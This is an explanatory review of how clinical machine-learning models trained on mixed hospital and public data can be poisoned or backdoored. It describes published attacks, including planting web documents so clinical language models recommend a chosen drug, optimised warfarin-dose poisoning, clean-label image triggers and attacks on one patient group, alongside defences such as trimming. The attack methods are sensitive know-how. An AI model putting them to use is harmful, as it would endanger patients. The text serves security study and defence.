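# Security risks from training clinical models on private hospital data and public datasets

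## Why clinical models combine hospital records with public data

A clinical machine-learning model is a program that takes in information about a patient, such as an X-ray, a doctor's note or blood results, and returns a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a piece of text. Developers train it on past data instead of writing the medical rules by hand, and very often that data is part private and part public. The private part is records that only the hospital or its partners hold. The public part is anything outsiders can also obtain, including published image collections, journal articles, web text and ready-made models posted for download.

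A hospital can control access to its own records, but not to the public data used alongside them. Outsiders can study the public data for as long as they like, and sometimes they can change it before a developer downloads it. An attacker might use this access to make the finished model give wrong answers that suit the attacker, or to extract information about the patients in the hospital's records. Developers combine private and public data in different ways for ordinary reasons, and both risks depend a good deal on the method they use.

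### Training, poisoning and backdoors

A model that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease can be trained by supervised learning, the most familiar kind of training. Each record pairs an input (the photograph) with a label (an eye doctor's grade). The model contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which it uses to compute a grade for each photograph. The training software measures how far that grade is from the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the records, the developers freeze the weights, which make up the finished model. This procedure doesn't check why a pattern goes with a label. If every photograph of a diseased eye happened to come from one camera, detecting traces of that camera would reduce the error just as well as detecting signs of disease.

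Developers also use self-supervised learning, which doesn't require labels. The software hides part of a record and trains the model to predict the hidden part.

The training distribution is the pattern of inputs and labels from which developers draw training records. It includes how often each disease occurs, which scanners made the images, and how doctors word their notes. For example, chest X-rays from an intensive-care unit show fluid on the lungs far more often than those from a screening clinic.

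Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (Das, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drug company that releases a few targeted documents on the web so that language models will recommend its product for every kind of pain. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, a chest X-ray model might read films correctly except for those with a small white square in one corner, which it always reports as healthy. For a model that reads clinical notes, the trigger might be an odd phrase in the patient's history. Ordinary accuracy tests will usually miss a backdoor because their test records do not contain the trigger.

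Das and colleagues also use "trigger word" for the drug name they wanted the model to produce in its answers (Mesna, where the right answer was Tylenol). In most security research, the term refers only to the pattern in the input.

### Why a hospital's own records run short

Some diseases are too rare for any one hospital to supply enough training data. Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, has an incidence of about 3 in 100,000 people. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) argue that no single site can collect enough varied scans of it to train a dependable model. Even a very large hospital can have too few cases to answer a specific question. In *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) wanted to predict whether patients with wet macular degeneration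 in one eye would develop it in the other within a year. Among 186,651 patients of Moorfields Eye Hospital in London with linked admission records, they found 819 whose second eye had developed the disease and who had a retinal image from the year before.

Labelling is another problem because it takes doctors' time. For the model in *RETFound-enhanced community-based fundus disease screening*, three ophthalmologists independently graded every photograph, and a senior retinal specialist joined them to settle disagreements. The 7,560 images in the development set alone required at least 22,680 separate readings. Pretraining on other data can reduce this work. *Foundation models in ophthalmology* describes REMEDIS, a Google framework that trains first on labelled photographs of everyday things and then on unlabelled retinal images. Adapting it to an outside dataset required 93% fewer labels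 than ordinary supervised training. This gain is not guaranteed. Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues (2020) noted in *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* that studies of transfer from natural to medical images had produced some contradictory results.

A single hospital's patients may not represent the people a model is later used on. Zhou and colleagues pretrained RETFound partly on images from 37,401 people with diabetes at Moorfields, a London hospital. The model predicted stroke from other Moorfields patients' photographs with an AUROC of 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops the disease above a random one who does not, so random guessing gives 0.5. On volunteers from UK Biobank, a national research cohort with a different age and ethnic profile and different cameras, the AUROC fell by 0.16. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare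 AI algorithms* notes that brain-tumour models also perform worse at unseen hospitals whose scanners and populations differ from those behind the training data. Public data from elsewhere can widen the training distribution, but RETFound's pretraining already included some, and its performance still fell.

Pati and colleagues list the obstacles to using another hospital's records: privacy, data ownership, intellectual property, network and storage limits, and laws that differ between countries. Restrictions can also apply to the trained model. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) describes software that removes identifying details from medical notes. Its developers published 6,493 synthetic Dutch training notes for anyone to use. They do not share the 4,470 real hospital notes, even on request, or the weights of the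 model trained on them. For a developer without a partner hospital, public material may be the only outside data available.

### Four ways of mixing

The simplest method is pooling, which combines private and public records in one training set. The University of Florida's GatorTronGPT, a text generator described in *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare*, was trained on 82 billion words of hospital text and 195 billion words from the Pile, a public collection of English writing. About 70% of its training text was public. An outsider can learn from the paper which public collections were used and in what proportion, and can then read them. The hospital's notes remain private, although the public records may contain clues about them.

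In pretraining followed by fine-tuning, a developer first trains a model on public data, or downloads one that somebody else has trained, and then continues training it on private records. Das and colleagues fine-tuned BioGPT, a public biomedical language model, on 65,000 de-identified notes (without names and other identifying details) from breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. They then attacked it in two ways. In one, the attacker had some breast-cancer text and could insert training examples but could not see the weights. In the other, the attacker had the weights and could edit them. *Differentiating Choroidal Melanomas and Nevi Using a Self-Supervised Deep Learning Model* reports the same kind of fine-tuning with RETFound, on images of an eye cancer and of the harmless moles that resemble it.

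When a hospital fine-tunes an existing model, an outsider can often download the same starting weights and experiment on them. For some models the original data is available too. *A computationally frugal, open-source chest CT foundation model for thoracic disease detection* reports that TANGERINE, an open model for chest CT scans, was pretrained only on publicly available datasets. The hospital may never handle the public data itself, but its model inherits whatever the upstream developers put in. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences in healthcare AI by Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), suggests that researchers who collect the original datasets and design such starting models may be best placed to compromise the systems built on them.

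A hospital can also add public data only for diagnoses of which it has too few examples. Suppose it holds 20,000 skin images, 40 of which show a rare tumour, and adds 400 public images of that tumour. The public images then make up about 2% of the training set but 91% of the images of that tumour. An outsider who finds those 400 images has most of the model's training examples of the tumour, which the 2% figure for the whole dataset does not show.

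Google's MedGemma 1.5, a model for medical images and text, comes close to this pattern. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes expanding an internal skin dataset with images from a large Japanese hospital and 40,269 examples from ISIC, a public skin-lesion archive. ISIC accounts for about a quarter of the skin examples added for that version. However, the report does not give rare diagnoses as the reason for the expansion.

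The remaining method is to pretrain a model on public data and then train it jointly across hospitals, which is usually called federated learning. A central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on local records and returns only the changes to the weights, which the server combines into a new version and sends out again. Pati and colleagues used this method for glioblastoma. They trained an initial model on 231 public cases from BraTS, a brain-tumour competition, mainly because training converges faster this way than from random weights. Training then continued across 49 sites with 5,493 cases. The public cases remained in the training as a separate participant and made up about 4% of the total.

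Adding private hospital data improved the model. At hospitals that had taken no part in training, the final model's tumour outlines matched the experts' outlines 15 to 27% better than the initial public model's did, depending on the tumour region. The public data may also have had a lasting effect. When the four largest sites each continued training alone from the public model, the combination of their four models did not differ significantly from the final joint model. Pati and colleagues suggest that the variety in the public cases may have carried over into the sites' models.

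Outsiders can obtain the public cases and the final model, which the team released. Participating hospitals also receive intermediate versions of the model. Nobody at the centre sees the records, so errors are hard to find. One site's tumour outlines were faulty, and the team noticed only after training had finished. That site had only 46 cases, and the errors seem to have had little effect on the joint model.

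### Models whose developers disclose the mix

Few developers publish the exact proportions of hospital and public data in their training sets. The figures below come from the technical papers on RETFound, GatorTron and two versions of MedGemma. The MedGemma shares were calculated by adding up the datasets that Google lists.

| Model and data type | Private part | Public part | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
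| RETFound, retinal photographs | 815,468 | 88,702 | 9.8% |
| RETFound, OCT scans | 627,133 | 109,309 | 14.8% |
| GatorTron, words of text | over 82 billion | about 9 billion | about 10% |
| MedGemma (2025), images other than pathology | 357,908 | 277,302 | about 44% |
| MedGemma 1.5 (2026), newly added image examples | 1,505,633 | 80,237 | about 5% |

RETFound combines pooling with public pretraining. Zhou and colleagues started with weights trained on ImageNet, a public set of about 1.4 million everyday photographs. They then trained the model on the pooled retinal images by hiding 75% of each image and having it reconstruct the hidden part. They made one version for colour photographs of the retina and another for OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. A comparison model that skipped ImageNet did worse on most tasks, so the everyday photographs seem to help, though the two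 models predicted stroke in UK Biobank about equally well. None of the three comparison models left out only the public retinal images, so the contribution of those images is unknown.

The University of Florida and the chip maker NVIDIA built GatorTron, a language model for clinical notes. In *A large language model for electronic health records*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) combined 290 million of the university's notes, from about 2.5 million patients, with 6 billion words from the biomedical literature index PubMed, 2.5 billion from Wikipedia and 0.5 billion from MIMIC-III, a public set of hospital records. They replaced names and other identifiers in the university's notes with dummy text and trained the model to guess hidden words.

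The GatorTron results give some idea of how much hospital notes add. BioMegatron, an earlier model of similar size to the smallest GatorTron, was trained only on PubMed and Wikipedia. It scored 83.9% on a test of whether one clinical statement follows from another, while the smallest GatorTron scored 86.7%. The two scored almost the same on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Hospital notes helped, but models could already learn much of the ability from public text.

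The public and private shares of MedGemma's training data are harder to determine. *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2025) lists about 635,000 image-text pairs outside pathology. The largest public source is MIMIC-CXR, with 231,483 chest X-ray examples, and the largest licensed source is a set of 199,258 retinal photographs from EyePACS, a screening programme for diabetic eye disease. The report describes another 32.6 million pathology image patches as "internal". Yet Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* lists two public cancer research collections, TCGA and CAMELYON, among the training sources, along with SCIN, a public skin image set that has no row of its own in the report's table. The public share may therefore be higher than the table suggests.

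The number of records in a dataset can also be a poor guide to their influence on a model. Google's team retrained MedGemma's image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers, on a mix in which all medical data together had a weight of 2%. The rest was the general image data from the encoder's original training. In the next stage, which adapted the language component to the new encoder, medical images had a weight of 10%. Most of the training mix in both stages was therefore unrelated to medicine.

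### The main public sources and how open they are

Datasets described as "public" vary widely in how easy they are to access. MIMIC, the best-known family of open hospital data, comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It includes intensive-care records and notes (MIMIC-III and its successor MIMIC-IV) and chest X-rays with radiologists' reports (MIMIC-CXR). The research archive PhysioNet distributes the patient-level files under credentialed access, which requires applicants to identify themselves, complete a course on research with human subjects, and sign an agreement not to re-identify patients or pass the data on. Many legitimate researchers have gained access this way, and a determined attacker could too, but the process leaves a name on file. The limits constrain even large companies. For example, Sellergren and colleagues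 did not run OpenAI's o3 model on MIMIC-CXR, citing data privacy.

Chest X-ray collections from other institutions have fewer access requirements. Anyone can download the US National Institutes of Health's ChestX-ray14 without an application. Users of Stanford University's CheXpert must register and accept a research-use agreement.

Anyone can browse and download the skin images in the ISIC archive, which carry different Creative Commons licences. For MedGemma 1.5, Google used only those under CC-0, which waives all restrictions. SCIN, another skin dataset, is unusual because members of the public supplied the pictures themselves, after its makers recruited them through web search advertisements.

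Datasets that share a name may not be equally open, as the EyePACS retinal images show. Zhou and colleagues trained RETFound partly on the EyePACS images available on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site where users need an account and must accept the competition's rules. Google trained MedGemma on its own, larger EyePACS set, which it lists among its licensed data. Outsiders can therefore view the EyePACS images used for RETFound but have no such right to those used for MedGemma.

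General text is the most exposed data because anyone can read Wikipedia and PubMed abstracts, and Wikipedia is also open to public editing. Reposted copies of medical datasets are a separate problem because they may differ from the originals.

Finally, some pretrained weights are public. Users can download MedGemma from the model-sharing site Hugging Face after logging in and accepting the terms, and Google's *MedGemma model card* there states that "Requests are processed immediately". The RETFound and GatorTron teams have also released their models. Outsiders with no access to Moorfields scans or Florida doctors' notes can therefore examine weights shaped by those records. The MedDeID developers ruled out this kind of release for their hospital-trained model.

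Many of these models also build on pretrained models that learned from the same public datasets. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* covers fine-tuning on South Asian records, and two of the four downloadable medical models it considers, GatorTron and ClinicalBERT, had already been trained on MIMIC-III. The overlap is greater in chest imaging. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* required models with no previous exposure to MIMIC-CXR for part of its analysis, which ruled out three specialised X-ray models for that part and two more from the entire study.

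## What public data reveals about the rest of the training set

An outsider who downloads the public part of a clinical training set has some of the exact records the model was trained on. These records also give the outsider a rough idea of the private ones, since chest X-rays in a public archive look much like those in a hospital's own files. How accurate that idea is depends on the public share of the training set and on how much the hospital's patients differ from the people in the public data. In several published experiments, attackers did about as much damage with similar data as with the real training set. But the similar data usually came from the same collection as the training set, which made the attacks easier than they would be against a hospital.

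### Reading data and changing data

Outsiders can both read and edit Wikipedia, but with other datasets an attacker may be able to do only one of these. A researcher with credentialed access to MIMIC can read the patient files but cannot alter the copy that PhysioNet sends to others. A dishonest employee at one hospital in a joint project could add false records to the shared training set without seeing another hospital's patients.

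In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) proposed the FAIL checklist, which describes four of an attacker's abilities separately: the attributes of a record they can read (features), what they know about the learning method (algorithms), the labelled training records they hold (instances), and the attributes they can change (leverage).

One test case is a program that predicts which software flaws hackers will exploit, using Twitter posts and official databases of flaws. An attacker can read both sources and post as many tweets about a flaw as they like, but they cannot edit the databases or add a flaw to the training set. A patient who fills in a hospital's online symptom form would similarly control their answers but not the blood results stored with them.

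### Degrees of knowledge

An attacker can realistically know the full training set of a model trained only on public downloads. When a developer combines private and public records, outsiders can get only the public part, which for GatorTronGPT is about 70% of the training text.

An attacker who has none of the real training records can use a surrogate dataset in their place. For a model trained entirely on private X-rays, the surrogate might be X-rays from another hospital's public archive. The least informed attacker knows only the task, for example that a hospital is building a pneumonia detector, and must find or invent suitable data.

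Security researchers often describe these attackers as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but they disagree on what the terms mean. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) defines a white-box attacker as one who has data from the same distribution as the training set and a model of the same design. A grey-box attacker has the data but can only approximate the model. A black-box attacker doesn't know the data, the model or the task, and works from public or synthetic substitutes. Other papers assume a black-box attacker knows far more. Suciu and colleagues pointed out that in one earlier study such an attacker knew every feature the model used, while in another they had only the raw data. A claim that an attack "works in the black-box setting" therefore means little unless the reader checks what the attacker knew.

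An attack can succeed far less often when the attacker has incomplete knowledge. Suciu and colleagues tested this with an evasion attack, which alters the input to a trained model rather than its training data. Their target was a model trained on a single public dataset to read handwritten digits. An attacker who knew everything about the model succeeded about 80% of the time, but with only part of the training set, success fell to 19% in one test. An earlier study had found that success stayed above 80% with limited data, and the team attributed the difference to how that study's attacker had enlarged their dataset.

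In another test, the attacker could not see the edges of the images. The attack still seemed to work well on the attacker's own copy of the model, but it mostly failed on the real one. Attackers who practise on such a copy may therefore overestimate their chances.

### How mixing narrows the gap

Some simple algebra shows how the public share of a pooled training set affects an outsider's view of it. Suppose that a share λ of the training distribution is public and the rest is private. Then

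P_train = λP_pub + (1 − λ)P_priv

where each P is a pattern of inputs and labels. Subtracting P_pub from both sides gives

P_train − P_pub = (1 − λ)(P_priv − P_pub)

The total variation distance, or TV, is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of records. If 45% of a hospital's chest X-rays show patients lying down and only 15% of the public ones do, the distance is at least 0.3. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and distributions with no overlap have a distance of 1. The equation above shrinks every difference by the same factor, so

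TV(P_train, P_pub) = (1 − λ) × TV(P_priv, P_pub)

If the distance between the public and private parts of a training set is 0.3, the distance between the public part and the whole set is 0.24 when a fifth of the data is public and 0.06 when four-fifths is. The same assumption gives 0.27 for RETFound's retinal photographs, 9.8% of which are public, and 0.09 for GatorTronGPT's training data. Nobody has published the real distances for either model.

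λ is the share of what the model sees during training, which may differ from the share of files on disk, as it did for MedGemma's image encoder. The formula also suits pooling better than pretraining followed by fine-tuning, where a model learns from the two parts one after the other.

For any fixed model, the error rates on the public data and the full training distribution can differ by no more than the distance between the two distributions. If an outsider measures an error rate of 10% on the public data and the distance is 0.06, the rate on the full training distribution must lie between 4% and 16%. If the distance is 0.24, the rate could be anything from 0 to 34%.

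This limit cannot be used to predict whether a poisoning attack will succeed. It applies to a fixed model, but poisoning changes the model, and two similar training sets can produce models that differ on the inputs an attacker cares about. A backdoor also involves inputs that contain a trigger, which may rarely occur in either distribution.

An average can also hide small groups. For example, the hospital with 20,000 skin images, 40 of which show a rare tumour, might add 400 public images of the same tumour. Every public image shows the tumour and hardly any private image does, so the distance between the two parts is close to 1. The gap between the public data and the whole training set is then about 0.98, and by this measure the public images are almost useless as a guide to the whole set. They would still be an excellent guide for an attacker interested only in the tumour, because 91%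 of the tumour images are public. If public and private images of the tumour are 0.3 apart, the gap for that diagnosis is less than 0.03.

The distance can also be large for medically irrelevant reasons. If one hospital's scanner prints a mark on every film and no public film has that mark, the distance between the private and public data is 1, even if the lungs look the same. Only experiments can show how much less effective an attack is when the attacker works from similar data.

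### Poisoning a warfarin-dosing model

Warfarin is a blood thinner with a narrow safe range. Too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on models that predict a patient's weekly warfarin dose from personal details, other medicines and variants of two genes. The models used four versions of linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up a patient's attributes, each multiplied by a weight. These included the common ridge and LASSO versions, which discourage large weights.

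The warfarin data, which covers about 5,700 patients, is public, as are the study's two non-medical datasets, on loans and house prices. No training set combined private and public records. The researchers sampled 1,400 records from each dataset, split each sample into equal thirds for training, validation and testing, and averaged the results of five runs. They varied the poisoning rate, the share of training records the attacker has added or altered, from 4% to 20%. At 20%, the attacker adds one false record for every four genuine ones.

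The best-informed attacker could read the whole training set and knew the learning method and trained weights. They could add records with any values in the normal range but could not alter existing ones. They aimed to make predictions worse for patients in general.

The team described the attacker's problem as two optimisations, one inside the other:

- Outer problem: choose the false records D_p that maximise W(D′, θ_p), the model's error on a set of clean records D′.
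- Inner problem: θ_p is the set of weights that minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ), the training error on the genuine and false records together.

The problem is hard because every change to a false record also changes the model the hospital would get. For linear regression, the weights' response to such a change can be calculated with an exact formula. The formula follows from the fact that the training error has zero slope with respect to every weight at the best fit, both before and after the change.

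The attacker first copies genuine records and flips the dose in each copy towards the opposite end of the range. The attack then changes each copy slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, refits the model, and repeats until the error stops rising. Earlier attacks, designed for models that sort inputs into categories, kept each label fixed during this search. Here the attacker could usually do more damage by adjusting the false dose along with the patient's other details.

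A much simpler statistical attack needs only the averages of the patient attributes, a table of how they vary together, and the ability to query the model. The attacker generates artificial patients with those statistics, pushes each attribute to its highest or lowest allowed value, asks the model for a dose, and records the dose at the opposite extreme. This attack was generally less damaging than the optimised one, although it did 11% more damage on the loan data with LASSO. It took a fraction of a second, while the optimised attack could take minutes. An attacker might be able to estimate the statistics from a public dataset without seeing any private records.

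For warfarin, the team compared each patient's predicted dose before and after the optimised attack. At the 20% poisoning rate the changes were spread as follows:

| Share of patients with a smaller change | Ridge | LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 37% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 75% | 274% | 224% |
| 90% | 460% | 359% |

The median change for LASSO was 139%, and a tenth of patients had changes of at least 359%. The paper describes the 93% figure as an average change for three-quarters of patients, but it is a lower quartile, so it is the smallest change in that group. A dose cannot fall by more than 100%, so larger changes must be overdoses unless the model predicted negative doses. At a poisoning rate of 8%, half the patients still had changes of about 75% or more.

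These effects are very large, which might limit the danger in practice. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, and a 139% increase would raise it to about 72 mg. A doctor or pharmacist would have a good chance of noticing if a model kept suggesting such doses. A rate of 20% is also at the top of what researchers usually assume an attacker could manage.

### The same attack with surrogate data

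Jagielski and colleagues then tested an attacker who could no longer see the training set but still knew the learning method and which patient attributes the model used. This attacker built false records from a surrogate dataset and added them to the real training set. The researchers measured the damage by mean squared error, the average squared difference between predictions and true values. The table gives this damage as a multiple of what the same attack did when the attacker built the false records from the real training data.

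| Dataset | Attack | LASSO | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | Optimised | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| Warfarin | Statistical | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Loans | Optimised | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Loans | Statistical | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| House prices | Optimised | 1.78 | 0.48 |
| House prices | Statistical | 1.03 | 0.89 |

On the warfarin data, attackers with surrogate data did between 0.93 and 1.30 times as much damage as attackers with the real training data. The surrogate data sometimes produced a stronger attack, probably because the search stops at the first set of false records it cannot improve by small steps, and a different starting point sometimes leads to a more damaging set. The house-price results vary much more, and the researchers said the exceptions needed further study.

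The result suggests that keeping records secret may not protect a hospital, but the paper does not explain how the team drew the surrogate dataset. It names no second source of warfarin patients, so the surrogate records most likely came from the same 5,700-patient collection. If so, the two sets differ only by chance, and the total variation distance between their underlying distributions is zero. The experiment would then show that an attacker does not need the exact records, but not that an attack would work without data on the same kind of patients.

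A real hospital's patients may well differ from those in the public dataset. Variants of the two warfarin genes are more common in some populations than in others, and doctors at one hospital may prescribe warfarin for different conditions or alongside different drugs. False records tuned to the public patients could do less damage there, or just as much, since a grossly wrong dose shifts the model's weights whatever the local population. The study provides no evidence either way.

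### Trimming away false records

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence, called TRIM, that does not depend on secrecy. It first fits a model to a random subset of the records, as many as there are genuine ones. It then measures the model's error on every record, keeps the same number of records with the smallest errors, and refits the model to those. It repeats these steps until the error stops falling. False records that would do much harm tend to lie far from the pattern of the others, so TRIM discards most of them. Any that remain are close enough to genuine records to have little effect.

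The team proved a limit on the damage. Let α be the number of false records divided by the number of genuine ones. For ordinary regression, there is always a group containing a share 1 − α of the genuine records on which

error of the trimmed model ≤ (1 + α/(1 − α)) × error of a model trained on clean data

The limit holds no matter how the attacker chose the false records. When α is 0.2, the factor is 1.25. This α corresponds to a poisoning rate of about 17%, because the rate counts false records as a share of the whole training set. At a poisoning rate of 20%, α is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33.

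This guarantee applies only to the best possible choice of subset, and TRIM's step-by-step search may settle on a worse one. The guarantee also leaves out up to a quarter of genuine records at the 20% rate. These could be the records of patients with unusual needs, which are hard to predict and easy to mistake for false ones.

In the experiments, TRIM kept mean squared error no more than 1% above that of a model trained on clean data, for both ridge and LASSO. Older methods did much worse. In one test on house prices, the attack multiplied the error by 60, and Huber regression, a standard technique that gives less weight to outliers, made the error more than three times worse than no defence.

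TRIM has a practical weakness, however, because the user must tell it how many records are false. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) tested TRIM with different guesses on three datasets, including the warfarin one, each poisoned at a rate of 4%. If the guess was too low, TRIM left false records in the data, and if it was too high, TRIM removed genuine ones and the error rose again.

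The same researchers tested a weaker and more realistic attacker on the warfarin data. This attacker knew nothing about the model and could not read the training set, but had a random quarter of the same public dataset to use as a surrogate. The training set came from the other three-quarters. The attacker could add records but not alter existing ones. The attack took patients with very high or very low doses, kept their other details, and moved each dose to the opposite end of the range.

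The team set the poisoning rate at 2% because one dishonest contributor could have added roughly that share of false records. The warfarin dataset combines records from 59 contributors, so an average contributor supplied about 1.7% of it.

Across seven types of model, the median error rose by 29%, and the number of patients whose predicted dose fell within 20% of the correct one dropped by 21%. These changes are far smaller than those in the 2018 study, but the increase in error could be harder to notice. Huber regression was almost unaffected this time, with its error rising only from 8.40 to 8.46, so a defence that fails against carefully optimised records can evidently still work against cruder ones.

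Müller and colleagues improved TRIM so that the user no longer has to know the poisoning rate. Their version, iTrim, runs TRIM several times with increasing guesses of that rate and measures the error on the records that remain. The error falls steeply as false records are removed, then levels off once they are gone. iTrim uses the guess at which the error levels off. With this defence, the median error on the poisoned warfarin data was 8.51, compared with 8.49 on clean data, and the median loss of acceptable doses fell to zero.

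The average run took 1.6 minutes, so little computing time is needed for models of this size. However, the attack was easy to catch because each false record paired an ordinary patient with an extreme dose, which produces the kind of large error that trimming is designed to remove. The false records were not designed to get past iTrim, so it is unclear how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it.

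### Backdoors from one class of images

The warfarin attackers wanted to make a model less accurate for everyone, but an attacker planting a backdoor wants one particular wrong answer and may need to know only about the records labeled with that answer. For example, someone who wanted a model to classify diseased scans as healthy would mainly need scans of healthy people, which are plentiful in public archives.

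*NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on everyday photographs and faces with a clean-label attack, in which every altered record still carries a label that looks correct. Such attacks are usually weak because, if a picture labelled "bird" contains both a bird and a trigger, the model can learn the label from the bird and ignore the trigger. Earlier methods overcame this weakness by using images from every class.

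The Narcissus attacker had images of the target class, the one they wanted the model to choose, and public images from other datasets with none of the classes in the victim's data. They could alter a few target-class images but could not see the victim's model or the rest of its training data. They first trained their own model on the unrelated public images and then briefly on the target class. They used this model to find a faint pattern that made target-class images look even more typical of their class, and this pattern served as the trigger.

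The first victim model was trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker altered 25 of them, and the model then gave the attacker's chosen output for 97.36% of inputs carrying the trigger (the attack success rate). No earlier clean-label attack had a success rate above 6% with the same number of altered images. The model's accuracy on images without the trigger fell only slightly, from 95.59% to 95.20%. On a set of celebrity faces, altering three of 12,454 images was enough for a success rate of 99.89%.

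The attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 85.88% of the time even when the attacker used a poor surrogate trained only on the unrelated public images. However, the attacker had to control the input when the target model was used, and the trigger in these tests was stronger at that point than in the training images.

A later study, *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), reported a much lower average success rate of 56.16% for Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with 25 altered images. The original tests all targeted the bird class and the later study mainly targeted a different one, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, the 97% figure should not be taken as typical.

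Nguyen and colleagues studied which images an attacker should alter. Their attacker supplied the images for one class, had no other training data, and knew nothing about the victim's model. The attacker ran the images through a public pretrained model and picked those that looked least like the rest of the class. These images have few of the features that usually indicate their label, so the victim's model relies more on the trigger. Selecting images this way raised the success rate of Narcissus from 56% to nearly 90%.

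Another test used a simpler trigger, a faint wave pattern, on 5% of the target class, or 0.5% of the whole training set. When the attacker could choose from the entire class, careful selection raised the success rate from 50.28% to 76.35%. When the attacker could see only a fifth of the class, selection achieved 68.92%, only about seven percentage points lower, while picking images at random achieved 45.27%.

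This is directly relevant to hospitals that use public images to add examples of a rare diagnosis. In the skin-tumour example, outsiders can see 91% of the class, far more than the fifth that was enough in these experiments. But none of these image experiments used medical data or trained on a mix of private and public data. The visible fifth also came from the same CIFAR-10 class as the hidden images, so the attacker didn't have to deal with differences in hospital, scanner or population.

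Another of the team's tests suggests that a public model trained on medical images might choose better from a set of medical scans. The ready-made model was trained on everyday photographs. On a public set of traffic signs, which look quite unlike those photographs, selecting images with it raised the success rate of the same trigger only from 48% to 55%. Several models trained on medical images are free to download.

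More recently, Feng and colleagues reported success rates of at least 90% with even fewer altered records. Their poisoning rate was 0.01% or less, which would be five images in a training set the size of CIFAR-10. They focused on the sparsely filled region between two classes, where a model has few examples to learn from and a handful of altered records can shift the dividing line. The attacker has a small dataset and a ready-made model, and can add poisoned records but can't control the training. They describe the attack as effective for white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers. They tested it on standard benchmarks, and their motivating examples are face-recognition locks and drones, so the figures don't show how well it would work against a clinical model.

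### Harming one group of patients

Some attackers may want a model to fail for a particular group of people while working normally for everyone else. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who uses a surrogate dataset to find a suitable group. The attacker can select people by recorded details such as age or race, or use a program to cluster similar records. The attacker then gives surrogate records from the chosen group the wrong label and adds them to the training set.

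The attack needs no trigger, so the attacker does not have to tamper with anyone's scan or notes later. The model makes more mistakes on patients in the group. If the group is distinct enough, the model can learn the false labels for it without changing its answers for other patients.

The experiments used photographs, faces, film reviews and census records, but no medical data. The attacker could add records but could not read the training set, alter existing records or see the trained weights. In most tests, the attacker knew the model's design. The team divided each public dataset into separate parts for training, testing and the attacker's use, so the attacker's data came from the same distribution as the training data.

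The attack added 126 images and produced a 74% error rate on one group of CIFAR-10 pictures, while accuracy on the rest stayed about the same. For a model that classified faces by gender, 29 added images raised the error in one group by 50%.

Those results are for the worst-affected groups, and most groups were harder to harm. In the census data, the team defined groups by education, race and gender and added as many false records as each group had members. The error rose by 47 percentage points in the worst-hit group, but by an average of only 15 points across the ten worst. An attacker willing to harm any group could use the surrogate data to look for a vulnerable one, but the attack might hardly work against a specific group chosen in advance.

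Trimming is less dependable here than it was for warfarin. The researchers tried TRIM and several other defences and found that all had limits against these attacks. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, no defence can fully protect models that base each prediction on the most similar records. If most of the records similar to a patient's are false, such a model has little genuine data to use. False records can most easily outnumber genuine ones in groups with few genuine records, and a small group may also have too few cases in the hospital's test data for anyone to notice the extra errors.

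## How altered records get into a training set and how many are needed

In the experiments on warfarin doses and everyday photographs, the researchers added the false records to the training set themselves. A real attacker needs a way to insert them, and there are several because clinical training data passes through dataset makers, hosting sites, model developers, partner hospitals and hospital staff before training starts. Most of these points have checks, but the checks mainly catch honest mistakes.

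In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue that a few hundred altered records are enough for an attack, however large the training set is. There is good evidence for this for language models but much less for medical imaging models.

### Original public releases

The team that assembles a public dataset can put anything in it. The people who supply its records also have some influence over its contents, including the members of the public who sent pictures to the skin dataset SCIN. Outsiders can download most medical archives but can't add to them. PhysioNet's training course and signed agreement apply to downloaders, so they don't protect against false records already in the first release.

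*Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) describes checks that dataset makers can run before they publish. Software confirms that each file follows DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and that no scans are missing. The makers also check that the metadata (details such as the type of image and the device) is consistent and biologically plausible. These checks would catch a corrupted file or an impossible value, but would probably miss a normal-looking X-ray with a faint trigger and a believable label.

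Corrections to published datasets can be haphazard. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) note in *Copycats* that the LIDC-IDRI website announces errors and updated labels for its lung scans in red type, which a hospital that downloaded the scans earlier might never see. Jiménez-Sánchez (2025) has since helped build a public review that links medical image datasets to later work about them, which should make known problems easier to find.

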